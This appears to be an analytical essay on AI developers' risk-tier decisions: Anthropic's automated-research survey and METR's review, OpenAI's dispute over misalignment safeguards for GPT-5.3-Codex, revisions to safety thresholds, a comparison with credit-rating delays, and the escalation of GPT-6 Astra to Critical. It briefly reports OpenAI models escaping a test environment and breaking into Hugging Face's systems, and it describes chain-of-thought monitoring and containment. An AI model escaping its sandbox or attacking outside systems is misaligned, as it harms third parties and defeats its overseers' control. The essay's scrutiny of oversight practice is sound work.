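In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied mainly on the same survey to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR saw the survey questions and some other unpublished material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which it finished in April under terms that would have let Anthropic block publication.

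The survey had a flaw that would have weakened it even if everyone answered honestly. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 49%. If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 3%, they would have given the same 16 answers of "unlikely" as if they had all thought it was 45%. With a cut-off of 5%, only the 3% estimate would justify a favourable tier. METR rated this a significant issue and suggested adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

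The survey's wording was also leading. Its title named the safety level at stake, and staff read in the opening lines that their answers would be a main input to ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR accepts that mentioning a survey's purpose isn't improper, and it rated the framing a minor issue. The table heading seems harder to defend than the title, because respondents saw what their employer expected before they answered.

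METR also thought that following up only with the five could bias the result, which can happen even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose 4 of 16 people believe that a model could do the job, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The survey will record six positive answers, three of them mistaken. If the company checks only the positive answers, it will remove those three but miss the believer who answered "unlikely" by mistake, so it will report three. That count is closer to the truth, one too low instead of two too high, but the remaining error favours the company.

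Anthropic has a partial defence for not rechecking the other eleven. If the usual mistake was to imagine an easier threshold, anyone who thought the model would miss that one would also expect it to miss the real one, so there was less need to ask them again. The defence doesn't cover people who changed their minds on reflection, since some of the eleven might have done the same. Employees may also find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to suspect strong pressure in this case, although it had only summaries of the exchanges, and it rated the issue minor.

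One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a negative one. The accurate result was therefore 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one who gave no usable answer, but the published result looked unanimous. METR rated the miscount a significant issue in its original review, then removed the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

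METR considered the small sample a minor weakness. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all answered "unlikely", up to 17% of all staff could plausibly have disagreed (the upper limit at 95% confidence). This sample wasn't random. Earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users of the models, while this one deliberately included people in general research and infrastructure roles. Anthropic explained that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, while the threshold concerns research across the company. But people who use a model less are also worse placed to judge what it could do with better tools. METR, which has run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, doubts that staff can answer such questions accurately, especially about models they have hardly used.

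Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, so a model that couldn't automate AI research presumably couldn't automate dangerous work in biology or hacking either. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully replacing researchers. A model that did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction might stay below AI R&D-4 and still create the danger the threshold was meant to identify.

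METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, largely because of its own tests and because there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research after months of public use. It found the evidence in the Risk Report inadequate, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone.

### A right answer from a lenient method

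METR's agreement doesn't show that Anthropic's method is sound, because even a lenient method usually gives the right answer while models are weak. For example, an even-handed method might clear 90% of models below a threshold and 10% of those above it, while a lenient method might clear 98% of those below and 70% of those above.

| Chance that the model is over the threshold, before assessment | After the even-handed method clears it | After the lenient method clears it |
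|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 4.5% | 23% |

If a model starts with a 5% chance of being over the threshold, a clearance from either method brings that chance below society's 5% cut-off. The lenient method looks more accurate here because it raises fewer false alarms, so a company that judges methods by their record would have no reason to replace it before a more capable model arrives. A clearance from the lenient method then leaves a 23% chance that the new model is over the threshold, and by that point the company trusts the method because of its record on easy cases.

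The outside evidence needed to support the conclusion about Opus 4.6 also comes too late to inform a model's first release, because it depends on months of harmless public use. METR notes that its review doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, and Anthropic thought it highly probable that near-future models could cross the threshold.

Admitting that a method is weak helps only if the admission changes something. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, thezvi complains that the company conceded several objections in substance but left its conclusions unchanged. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic's doubts did lead it to write the sabotage report, though they didn't change the designation.

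### What did High require of GPT-5.3-Codex?

OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on February 5, 2026, and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models with that rating. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model had met the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. OpenAI considers such results necessary for High but not sufficient, so it could have argued that the model belonged in a lower tier. It applied the higher tier as a precaution because it couldn't rule High out. Developers also use judgement after choosing a tier, when they decide what the tier requires.

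The dispute was about safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceives its developers, sabotages their research or escapes their control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a table that lists each tier's risks in one column and its safeguards in the next. For High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risk column describes a model that could get around OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

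OpenAI reads the two columns together. In its view, the safeguards are meant to address the risk listed beside them, and that risk arises only if a model is also capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this capability, so it concluded that the framework didn't require the safeguards. Some of the surrounding text supports this reading. The safeguards column is headed "risk-specific", and under the framework staff are to begin by identifying plausible ways harm could occur.

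The Midas Project reads the safeguards column as written and concludes that, because the model was High, any large-scale use inside OpenAI required the protections. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, also thought the text unambiguous. Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same view.

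The framework's separate entry on long-range autonomy is ambiguous on this point. It calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any category. OpenAI can read the entry as covering only autonomous models, because it comes under the heading of autonomy. Read literally, it covers every High model, including those that are High only in biology, which is more than the critics were asking for.

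The critics have the better reading. The framework lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can make in a safeguards report to show that a misaligned model couldn't cause severe harm. That suggests OpenAI should have made its argument about autonomy in such a report, where its Safety Advisory Group would have to judge whether the protections as a whole were sufficient. OpenAI instead used the argument to show that the requirement didn't apply. In April 2025, before the dispute, the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards of this kind. Its author had no stake in a model that didn't yet exist, but the description is a passing remark and doesn't discuss the condition about autonomy.

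OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression its critics describe. It didn't hide the issue, since it explained its intended meaning in the system card published with the model. But it had "recently realized" that the rule was unclear just as the rule was about to burden the company. It already monitored internal use of the model, but only after the fact, and acknowledged that this wouldn't have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

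### Two burdens of proof for one model

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company still had to decide whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy, and it admitted it had no robust test for that. It relied on its experts' judgement and on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer.

The evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex was mixed. The security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of a set of challenges that required planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, but a US government testing centre saw it make new findings after tens of hours of work on difficult hacking tasks. OpenAI wrote that the results of its simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

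OpenAI handled this uncertainty in opposite ways within the same document. It assumed that the model was High in hacking ability because it couldn't show otherwise, but assumed that the model lacked the relevant autonomy because it couldn't show that the model had it. If OpenAI had applied the first rule to both questions, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading of the framework. The company may have had a good reason for the difference, since it considered misuse by outsiders the more immediate danger and saw signs that the model had little tendency to misbehave. But that reason concerns how likely the model was to cause harm, rather than whether it was able to.

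California's Senate Bill 53 made tier decisions more consequential by requiring developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied, and the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Within months, it was much harder to argue that OpenAI's models lacked autonomy. In July, OpenAI described an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that had shown unwanted behaviour its existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model while it improved the safeguards. The same month, it disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that the model behind the attack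 clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). These events don't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the ability in February, but they do show how a developer can keep using a narrow reading after the facts stop supporting it, unless someone is responsible for checking whether those facts have changed.

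The breach raised another question of wording, because a model can reach Critical by exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. OpenAI could have read Critical narrowly when it assessed Astra, since Irregular had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target. It classified Astra as Critical anyway, so it doesn't always choose the reading most convenient for it.

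### Looking for a lean

The easiest way to find bias is to ask what the developer would have done with the opposite result. If all 16 employees had first answered "unlikely", would Anthropic have contacted any of them to check that they had understood the question? If an ambiguity in the framework had lightened OpenAI's duties, would the company have cleared it up on the day of a release? Outsiders can't know the answers, but a developer can commit to how it will handle results before it sees them.

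| Form of lean | What the developer could commit to in advance |
|---|---|
| Scrutinising only unwelcome answers | Recheck every answer, or the same share of welcome and unwelcome ones |
| Leading questions | Use neutral wording, or give half the respondents a version that leans the other way |
| Wide answer categories | Ask for a percentage, and say what average or minority view would prevent a rule-out |
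| Narrow readings of a rule | Publish the interpretation before testing the model |
| A burden of proof that changes | State, for each ability, what to assume when the evidence is unclear |

Most of these commitments take little effort. Testing two versions of a question is the exception, because it takes about 80 people per version to have a good chance of detecting wording that raises the share of worrying answers from 20% to 40%. With 16 respondents, Anthropic could not have measured the effect of its heading, so neutral wording was the only practical protection. None of the commitments would correct a mistake that everyone in the company shares, such as underestimating what a model could do with better tools.

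## When the thresholds change instead of the rating

A developer can interpret its evidence honestly and still assign its model a favourable risk tier by changing the threshold. Suppose a model scores 75 for dangerous ability and the stricter tier starts at 70. If the developer raises the threshold to 80 before assigning the tier, the model stays in the favourable tier even though no one has distorted a test or a judgement.

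Whether that is inflation depends on which threshold was right. The new rating is inflated if the danger begins at 70. But if 70 was a guess, 80 may be a better one, and keeping 70 would burden harmless models. Many early thresholds were guesses, because developers wrote them before any model had the relevant abilities. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024 the company turned that threshold into a checkpoint. When a model reaches it, the company does more testing and speeds up its preparation of stronger safeguards, but those safeguards are no longer required automatically. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the original threshold was a stopgap, and the company no longer thought these abilities called for the stronger safeguards.

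But it can be hard to tell whether a developer changed a rule because it learned something or because the rule was inconvenient. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it missed some requirements of its 2023 policy. It finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for. Soon after these failures, the October 2024 version extended the deadline to six months and dropped the sixfold figure. Anthropic's reasons are plausible (frequent deadlines led to rushed tests, and nobody could measure the margin confidently), and it disclosed the failures itself.

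Four questions help to separate a correction from a convenient change. Did the boundary rise or fall? Over time, honest corrections should move boundaries in both directions. Was a model close to it? If not, the developer gains nothing from the move yet. Did the developer publish its reason beforehand, so that outsiders could object and the reason couldn't have been fitted to a model's results? And did it re-rate earlier models under the new wording? If it didn't, readers can't tell whether a difference in ratings reflects a change in the models or only in the definition.

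### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI that does AI research several times since introducing it in October 2024. These are the main versions, with the first in the words of the company's own summary, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*:

| Version | What crosses the threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A model that can independently do complex AI research that typically requires human expertise | Elevated security, "potentially ASL-4 or higher", and extra safety assurances |
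| 2.1 (March 2025) | AI R&D-4: fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher | ASL-3 security and a written case that the company has reduced misalignment risks to acceptable levels |
| | AI R&D-5: dramatic acceleration, with two average years of growth in effective compute in one year | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Company plans for security research, monitoring and reporting; stronger security is a recommendation to the industry |
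| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress that plausibly comes from automation and seems likely to lead to more acceleration | Much the same as version 3.0 |

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy split one AI R&D threshold into two and reduced the security requirement for the lower one, AI R&D-4, from ASL-4 to ASL-3. ASL-3 security protects against theft by non-state attackers, while ASL-4 would also protect against states. The change had no immediate effect, but about eight months later Anthropic reported that it had difficulty ruling out AI R&D-4 for Claude Opus 4.5.

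A developer can also keep a threshold the same but weaken the safeguards required once a model crosses it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on May 14, 2025, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later, the company activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time. It argued that a weapons disaster was more likely to come from many users getting past a model's filters than from theft by one of the few employees able to steal it. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic published it just before the old requirement would have applied to a model it was selling.

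Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is the clearest case of a developer raising a threshold that a model was close to reaching. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out AI R&D-4 with confidence. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a version of the higher one.

Anthropic had little motive to avoid its old requirements by changing the thresholds, although the timing looks bad. It already had the required security and had written the misalignment case for Opus 4.6 anyway. Work on the new policy had begun about a year earlier. It added a threshold for high-stakes sabotage that requires only a "moderate capacity" for independent action and deception, so Anthropic now has to report on misalignment at what is probably a lower level of ability. However, Williams and Freund point out that the company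 no longer promises a case showing that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

In its July 2026 revision, Anthropic decided that AI tools would not cross the acceleration threshold if they only offset a slowdown, because progress might simply continue on its earlier trend. Suppose AI progress has run at one unit a year, and a chip shortage would now cut it to half a unit. If AI tools bring it back to one, progress is twice as fast as it would be without them, but no faster than before.

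The new wording is probably stricter than February's. Progress must now be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. February's version required double the average rate for 2018 to 2024. If that average was 1 unit a year and the fastest sustained rate was 1.2, the required pace rises from 2 units to 2.4. The threshold has also become harder for outsiders to check, because the current version gives no figure for the normal rate of progress. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) had grown about 35-fold a year, so R&D-5 meant roughly thousandfold growth (35²) in one year.

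This threshold changed when Anthropic was close to it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reported that Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, in an amended share prospectus. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

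If Anthropic made the July wording stricter to avoid the designation, it gained four months at most. It could have delayed the designation longer by pointing to Mythos 5.2. But a prospectus is an imperfect test of candour, because a company can be sued for hiding a risk from investors, who may also welcome news of rapid progress.

### Novel chemical and biological weapons

The threshold for novel weapons also changed twice in 2026. The May wording below is from version 3.3, and version 3.4 left it alone.

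| Version | Who gets the help | How much help | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Enough for a team with the skills of new PhD biologists to approximate a world-class state weapons team | Not stated |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Attackers such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | "Significantly help" them make and use a weapon | Far beyond COVID-19 |
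| 3.3 (May 2026) | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replace one of the world's few (perhaps hundreds of) leading specialists, from design to use | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The May revision made the threshold harder to cross in some cases and easier in others. A model that greatly speeds up a team's work on something far worse than COVID-19, but can't replace the specialist, could cross February's threshold but not May's. The revision also added models that can replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19. The first kind of model seems likely to arrive sooner, since helping an expert is usually easier than replacing one, so the revision probably makes a favourable tier easier to keep in the short term.

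ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of companies' terms, reports that Anthropic described the change as a clarification. That description understates the change, since the two models above would get different ratings. But the new wording has advantages. As thezvi observes, the thresholds went from simple statements to more specific ones, and a specific threshold leaves the developer less room to choose a convenient reading. The May version also compares the model's help with what people could do using the best AI of 2023. That fixed baseline prevents the risk creep described earlier.

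### Separating the threshold from the pause

Version 2.2 publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A footnote let Anthropic lower the required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund note that this escape clause had broadened since 2023, when it covered only an "extreme emergency".

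In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the general commitment and promised delays in two situations, both involving models that meet the automated research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. When nobody knows what competitors are doing, the new policy calls for less protection than the old one did because, as Williams and Freund explain, the default has reversed. The old policy started with strong safeguards and allowed weaker ones if competitors fell short, while the new one starts lower and requires more only if competitors do more or Anthropic has a clear lead.

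The argument for the change is that the threat of a pause gave Anthropic a reason to understate what its models could do. In the earlier example, the harm is 20 and the developer bears a quarter of it. If declaring a threshold crossed forces a pause that imposes a loss of 4 on the developer and prevents all the harm, the developer declares only when it thinks the chance that the model is over the threshold exceeds 80%. If a declaration brings only a report and some extra precautions, which impose a loss of 0.2 and prevent a fifth of the harm, the developer declares when it thinks that chance exceeds 20%.

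| Chance that the model is over the threshold | Expected harm prevented, with a pause | Expected harm prevented, without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (no declaration) | 2 |
| 90% | 18 | 3.6 |

The weaker rule does better when the evidence is doubtful, and the stronger one does much better when the evidence is nearly conclusive, provided that the developer keeps its word. The disagreement over version 3.0 is largely about whether Anthropic would have done so. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, so they saw less to lose than other critics did. But they thought even a shaky commitment had value, because breaking it would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and keeping it would have been a credible sign that the danger was serious. Publishing a report that the risk is high, with reasons for going ahead, won't get the same reaction. They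 also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting.

The new policy's reporting requirements are an improvement. They commit Anthropic to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from rivals' models. Anthropic's Risk Reports must also cover unreleased models that pose significant extra risks.

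The events of November 2026 are the best evidence so far of what the change did. Anthropic declared the research threshold met, as Karnofsky's argument would predict for a company that no longer faced an automatic pause. It then held models back anyway. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

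This is one case, and the pause is narrower than the old promise, which also covered training. The company can also end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would limit how fast AI improves itself, but still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations. California's Senate Bill 53 binds the company to that framework, so if a promise appears only in the voluntary policy, Anthropic can probably drop it without breaking the law.

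Critics could object that the document the state can enforce commits Anthropic to less than its better-known voluntary policy does. The company has a reason to keep it that way, since each extra promise in the enforceable document adds legal risk. Anthropic says it keeps the two separate because it wants the voluntary policy to focus on its most central measures, and because the law may define catastrophic risk differently. Those reasons justify having two documents, but they don't explain why a stronger promise should appear only in the voluntary one.

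Although the compliance framework is narrower in some respects, it covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, all of which version 3.0 of the voluntary policy left out. To tell whether Anthropic has loosened its rules, readers therefore have to follow the revisions of both documents.

### OpenAI and Google in 2025

OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, had four levels and tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion. The April 2025 version kept two levels and stopped tracking persuasion. Google revised its definitions in September 2025.

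| Revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Persuasion at OpenAI | A tracked risk with its own thresholds | Outside the framework, under rules on model behaviour and use |
| Hacking at Google | Significant help with high-impact attacks that cuts their cost at least tenfold | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
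| Weapons at Google | Significant help to attackers with few resources that makes mass casualties substantially easier to cause | Help to attackers with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Manipulation at Google | No threshold | Ability to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings, with severe harm |

When OpenAI removed the Low and Medium tiers, readers lost information about models below High. They could previously see that the company rated o1 Medium for persuasion, for example, and could follow models as they rose from Low to Medium. Now a model just below High and one far below it both go unlabelled, which compresses the favourable end of the scale even if every rating is correct. The change didn't in itself loosen any safeguards, because OpenAI could already release a Medium model.

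Dropping persuasion did more, because no amount of persuasive ability can now put an OpenAI model in a higher-risk tier. OpenAI's models were still one level below High, so the change had no immediate effect on the safeguards they needed. The company argued that other measures, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning, suited the problem better. Persuasion fits awkwardly in a framework for sudden or irreversible disasters, but Google added its manipulation threshold five months later, which suggests that a developer can include this kind of danger if it wants to.

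Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. The hacking threshold probably rose, because a model that makes attacks ten times cheaper but adds no severe harm crosses only the old one. The old wording was also easier to test, since a cost saving is simpler to estimate than worldwide harm. The weapons threshold may have fallen in one respect, because the new wording covers better-resourced attackers. Google's models were fairly close to both thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off the company's early warning for hacking, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had done the same for weapons.

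### The four questions applied

| Revision | Did the boundary rise or fall? | Was a model close? | When did the reason appear? | Did the developer re-rate earlier models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.1, research | Similar abilities, with lighter security for the lower level | Probably not | With the change | None announced |
| Anthropic 3.0, research | Rose | Yes | With the change | Those still on sale |
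| Anthropic 3.3, novel weapons | Rose for help, fell for harm | Unclear | With the change | Those still on sale |
| Anthropic 3.4, research | Probably rose | Yes | With the change | Those still on sale |
| OpenAI, Low and Medium | High stayed as the line for safeguards | Not applicable | With the change | None announced |
| OpenAI, persuasion | Disappeared | One level away | With the change | None announced |
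| Google, hacking and weapons | Probably rose for hacking, mixed for weapons | Fairly | With the change | None announced |

More of these boundaries rose than fell, and several rose when a model was close to them. Seven revisions are too few to establish a bias, especially as the companies also added thresholds in the same period. None of the companies gave outsiders a full explanation to challenge before it acted. Anthropic has slightly shortened its notice. In version 2.2 it promised to publish changes before they took effect, while version 3.0 allows it to publish them on the same day.

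Anthropic does best on re-rating, because its Risk Reports cover every model on public release. The contents of its August *Risk Report* (2026) include entries for changed thresholds and for models other than the main ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company also corrected a past assessment, raising its February risk estimate after finding a gap in its safeguards.

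But assessing old models under new wording doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. Baghai and colleagues applied old credit rating standards to later companies and showed that ratings had tightened. An AI developer could do the same by publishing its next model's tier under both the old threshold and the new one. This would take little extra work, since most of the evidence is the same, and any difference between the two ratings would show the effect of the revision. Even an inconclusive result would be useful. For example, if Anthropic had kept assessing its models against AI R&D-4 after February 2026, readers would know when it could no longer rule out that threshold.

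## Moving a model to a higher-risk tier

A rating that was right when assigned can be too favourable a year later if the borrower has weakened, or the AI models have become more dangerous, and the rater hasn't reacted. Credit rating agencies have a long record of reacting late. The usual example is Enron, an American energy company that hid much of its debt and collapsed in 2001.

| Date in 2001 | What happened |
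|---|---|
| October 16 | Enron announces a quarterly loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity |
| October 29 to November 5 | Moody's, S&P and Fitch each lower their grade but keep it above junk |
| November 8 | Enron corrects its accounts back to 1997 |
| November 9 | Moody's and S&P move Enron to the lowest investment grade, and a rival, Dynegy, agrees to buy it |
| November 28 | All three agencies cut Enron to junk, and Dynegy withdraws |
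| December 2 | Enron files for bankruptcy |

The agencies kept Enron's bonds at investment grade for 43 days after it announced the loss, until four days before it filed for bankruptcy. By then stock investors had largely lost confidence in the company, and its shares had fallen from about $90 the year before to about $4.

### Why agencies downgrade late

Some of the delay is deliberate, because rating agencies want stable ratings and wait until they think a change will last. Otherwise, a fund that isn't allowed to hold junk bonds could lose money by having to sell after every bad quarter and buy back after every good one. Altman and Rijken (2004), in *How Rating Agencies Achieve Rating Stability*, found that agencies don't change a rating until it is well out of line with the company's finances, and then tend to move it only part of the way.

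Other reasons are less respectable. An issuer that pays for its rating will resent a downgrade, and the agency has to admit that its earlier grade was wrong or out of date. Third parties may object too. On November 8, Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury secretary then at Citigroup, one of Enron's lenders, phoned a Treasury official to ask what the official thought of calling the agencies to encourage an alternative to an immediate downgrade. The official thought it was a bad idea.

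A downgrade can also cause the failure it predicts. Suppose a company earns 100 a year and pays 80 in interest while it is rated investment grade, but would have to pay 120 if it were rated junk. The company survives if the agency keeps the good rating and goes bankrupt if the agency downgrades it, so either rating would prove accurate. Gustavo Manso's *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (2013) concludes that agencies should consider how a rating affects the borrower's survival, as well as whether it is accurate. The same feedback can make a downgrade very abrupt. If the company's income slips from 81 to 79, it can no longer pay even the 80 in interest, and it goes straight from a good rating to default.

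Enron was exposed to this kind of feedback, since losing its investment grade could have forced it to repay almost $4 billion of debt early. But its accounts were false and it was already failing, so delaying the downgrade mostly gave other people more time to buy its bonds.

*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's, which is paid by the issuers it rates, with Rapid Ratings, a smaller firm that charged subscribers, to see how much the payment model matters. Moody's ratings were more stable, but it was slower to downgrade companies that were heading for default. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the fee, because Rapid Ratings calculates its grades from financial statements using a formula and doesn't consult the company's managers. Moody's could have been slower because it didn't want to upset clients or because it was waiting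 to see whether a bad quarter would pass.

### What carries over to AI

A credit rater that is six months behind will be too generous to borrowers in decline and too harsh on those that are recovering, so its preference for stability doesn't bias its ratings overall. AI developers' best models mostly get more capable, so errors from the same lag nearly always place them in too low a risk tier. If capability rises by two points a month and the higher-risk tier starts at 70, a developer that waits six months after reaching 70 to be sure will have models at 82 in the lower tier.

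Manso's defence of caution has no close counterpart for AI risk tiers, because calling a model Critical doesn't make it better at hacking, and the safeguards that follow make harm less likely. A developer could argue that announcing the designation might alert attackers or spur rivals, but that is a reason to keep it confidential for a while, and the developer could still apply the safeguards.

AI developers also seldom have to admit a mistake, because they usually escalate by putting a new model in a higher tier. Rating the new model High doesn't imply that the previous one should have been High too, whereas a credit rating agency that downgrades Enron is correcting its own earlier rating.

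### Four escalations

The table covers the best-known cases in which Anthropic or OpenAI first placed a model in a higher tier for some kind of risk. ChatGPT agent is a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and other tools by itself.

| Model and risk | Earlier warning | Evidence | Designation | Safeguards | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons | October 2024: Anthropic describes the ASL-3 safeguards it is building | Anthropic can't rule out help to people with basic scientific training | May 22, 2025, as a precaution | Active at release | May 22, 2025 |
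| ChatGPT agent, biology | June 2025: OpenAI says its models are approaching High | No definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm | July 17, 2025, as a precaution | Active at release | July 17, 2025 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, hacking | December 2025: OpenAI says it is planning as though each new model could be High | Thresholds met on all three tests, and High not ruled out | February 5, 2026, as a precaution | Misuse safeguards active at release, others disputed | February 5, 2026 |
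| GPT-6 Astra, hacking | August 7, 2026: OpenAI says it can't rule out Critical | Working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | September 1, 2026 | Judged sufficient on September 1 | September 3, 2026 |

In the three precautionary cases, the company raised the tier because it could not show that the model was safe enough for the lower one. Anthropic, for example, said it could not rule out the danger because the model had done better on tests. A credit rating agency following a stability policy would have waited for firmer evidence, so these decisions look much quicker than the downgrades of Enron.

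But in each of those cases, the public learned of the designation, the safeguards and the product on the same day. Anthropic had described its planned safeguards seven months before it needed them, including real-time filters on requests and answers, slower checks on past conversations, and procedures for responding to newly discovered jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). A responsible company would do this if it saw the threshold coming. It also means that Anthropic had already done most of the work the designation required by the time it made the designation.

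### Astra, from August 7 to September 3

Astra is the most informative case because OpenAI published its doubts before it had finished the safeguards. On the night of August 6, after several days of strong test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. It announced this the next day. It began moving its most capable models into isolated test environments with restricted network access and stronger encryption. It also set up monitors that read Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out as it works) and can trigger an interruption if the model starts to do something risky. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements.

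OpenAI gathered more evidence over the following weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the model's training data. So it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while writing much less text. In one attack it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI made the designation on September 1, based on these results and the experts' demonstrations on a browser and an operating system.

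*OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, pointed out that the Critical tier had been theoretical until then. OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and released the model two days later. It warned users that the extra safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

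The designation clearly delayed Astra's development and release, but it's hard to say by how much, because some of the delay had another cause. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, and held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra longer than that. It restarted the largest of these on August 28, four days before the designation. OpenAI would probably have done much of this whatever tier Astra was in, and it hasn't published the release date it originally planned, so outsiders can't calculate the delay that the tier caused.

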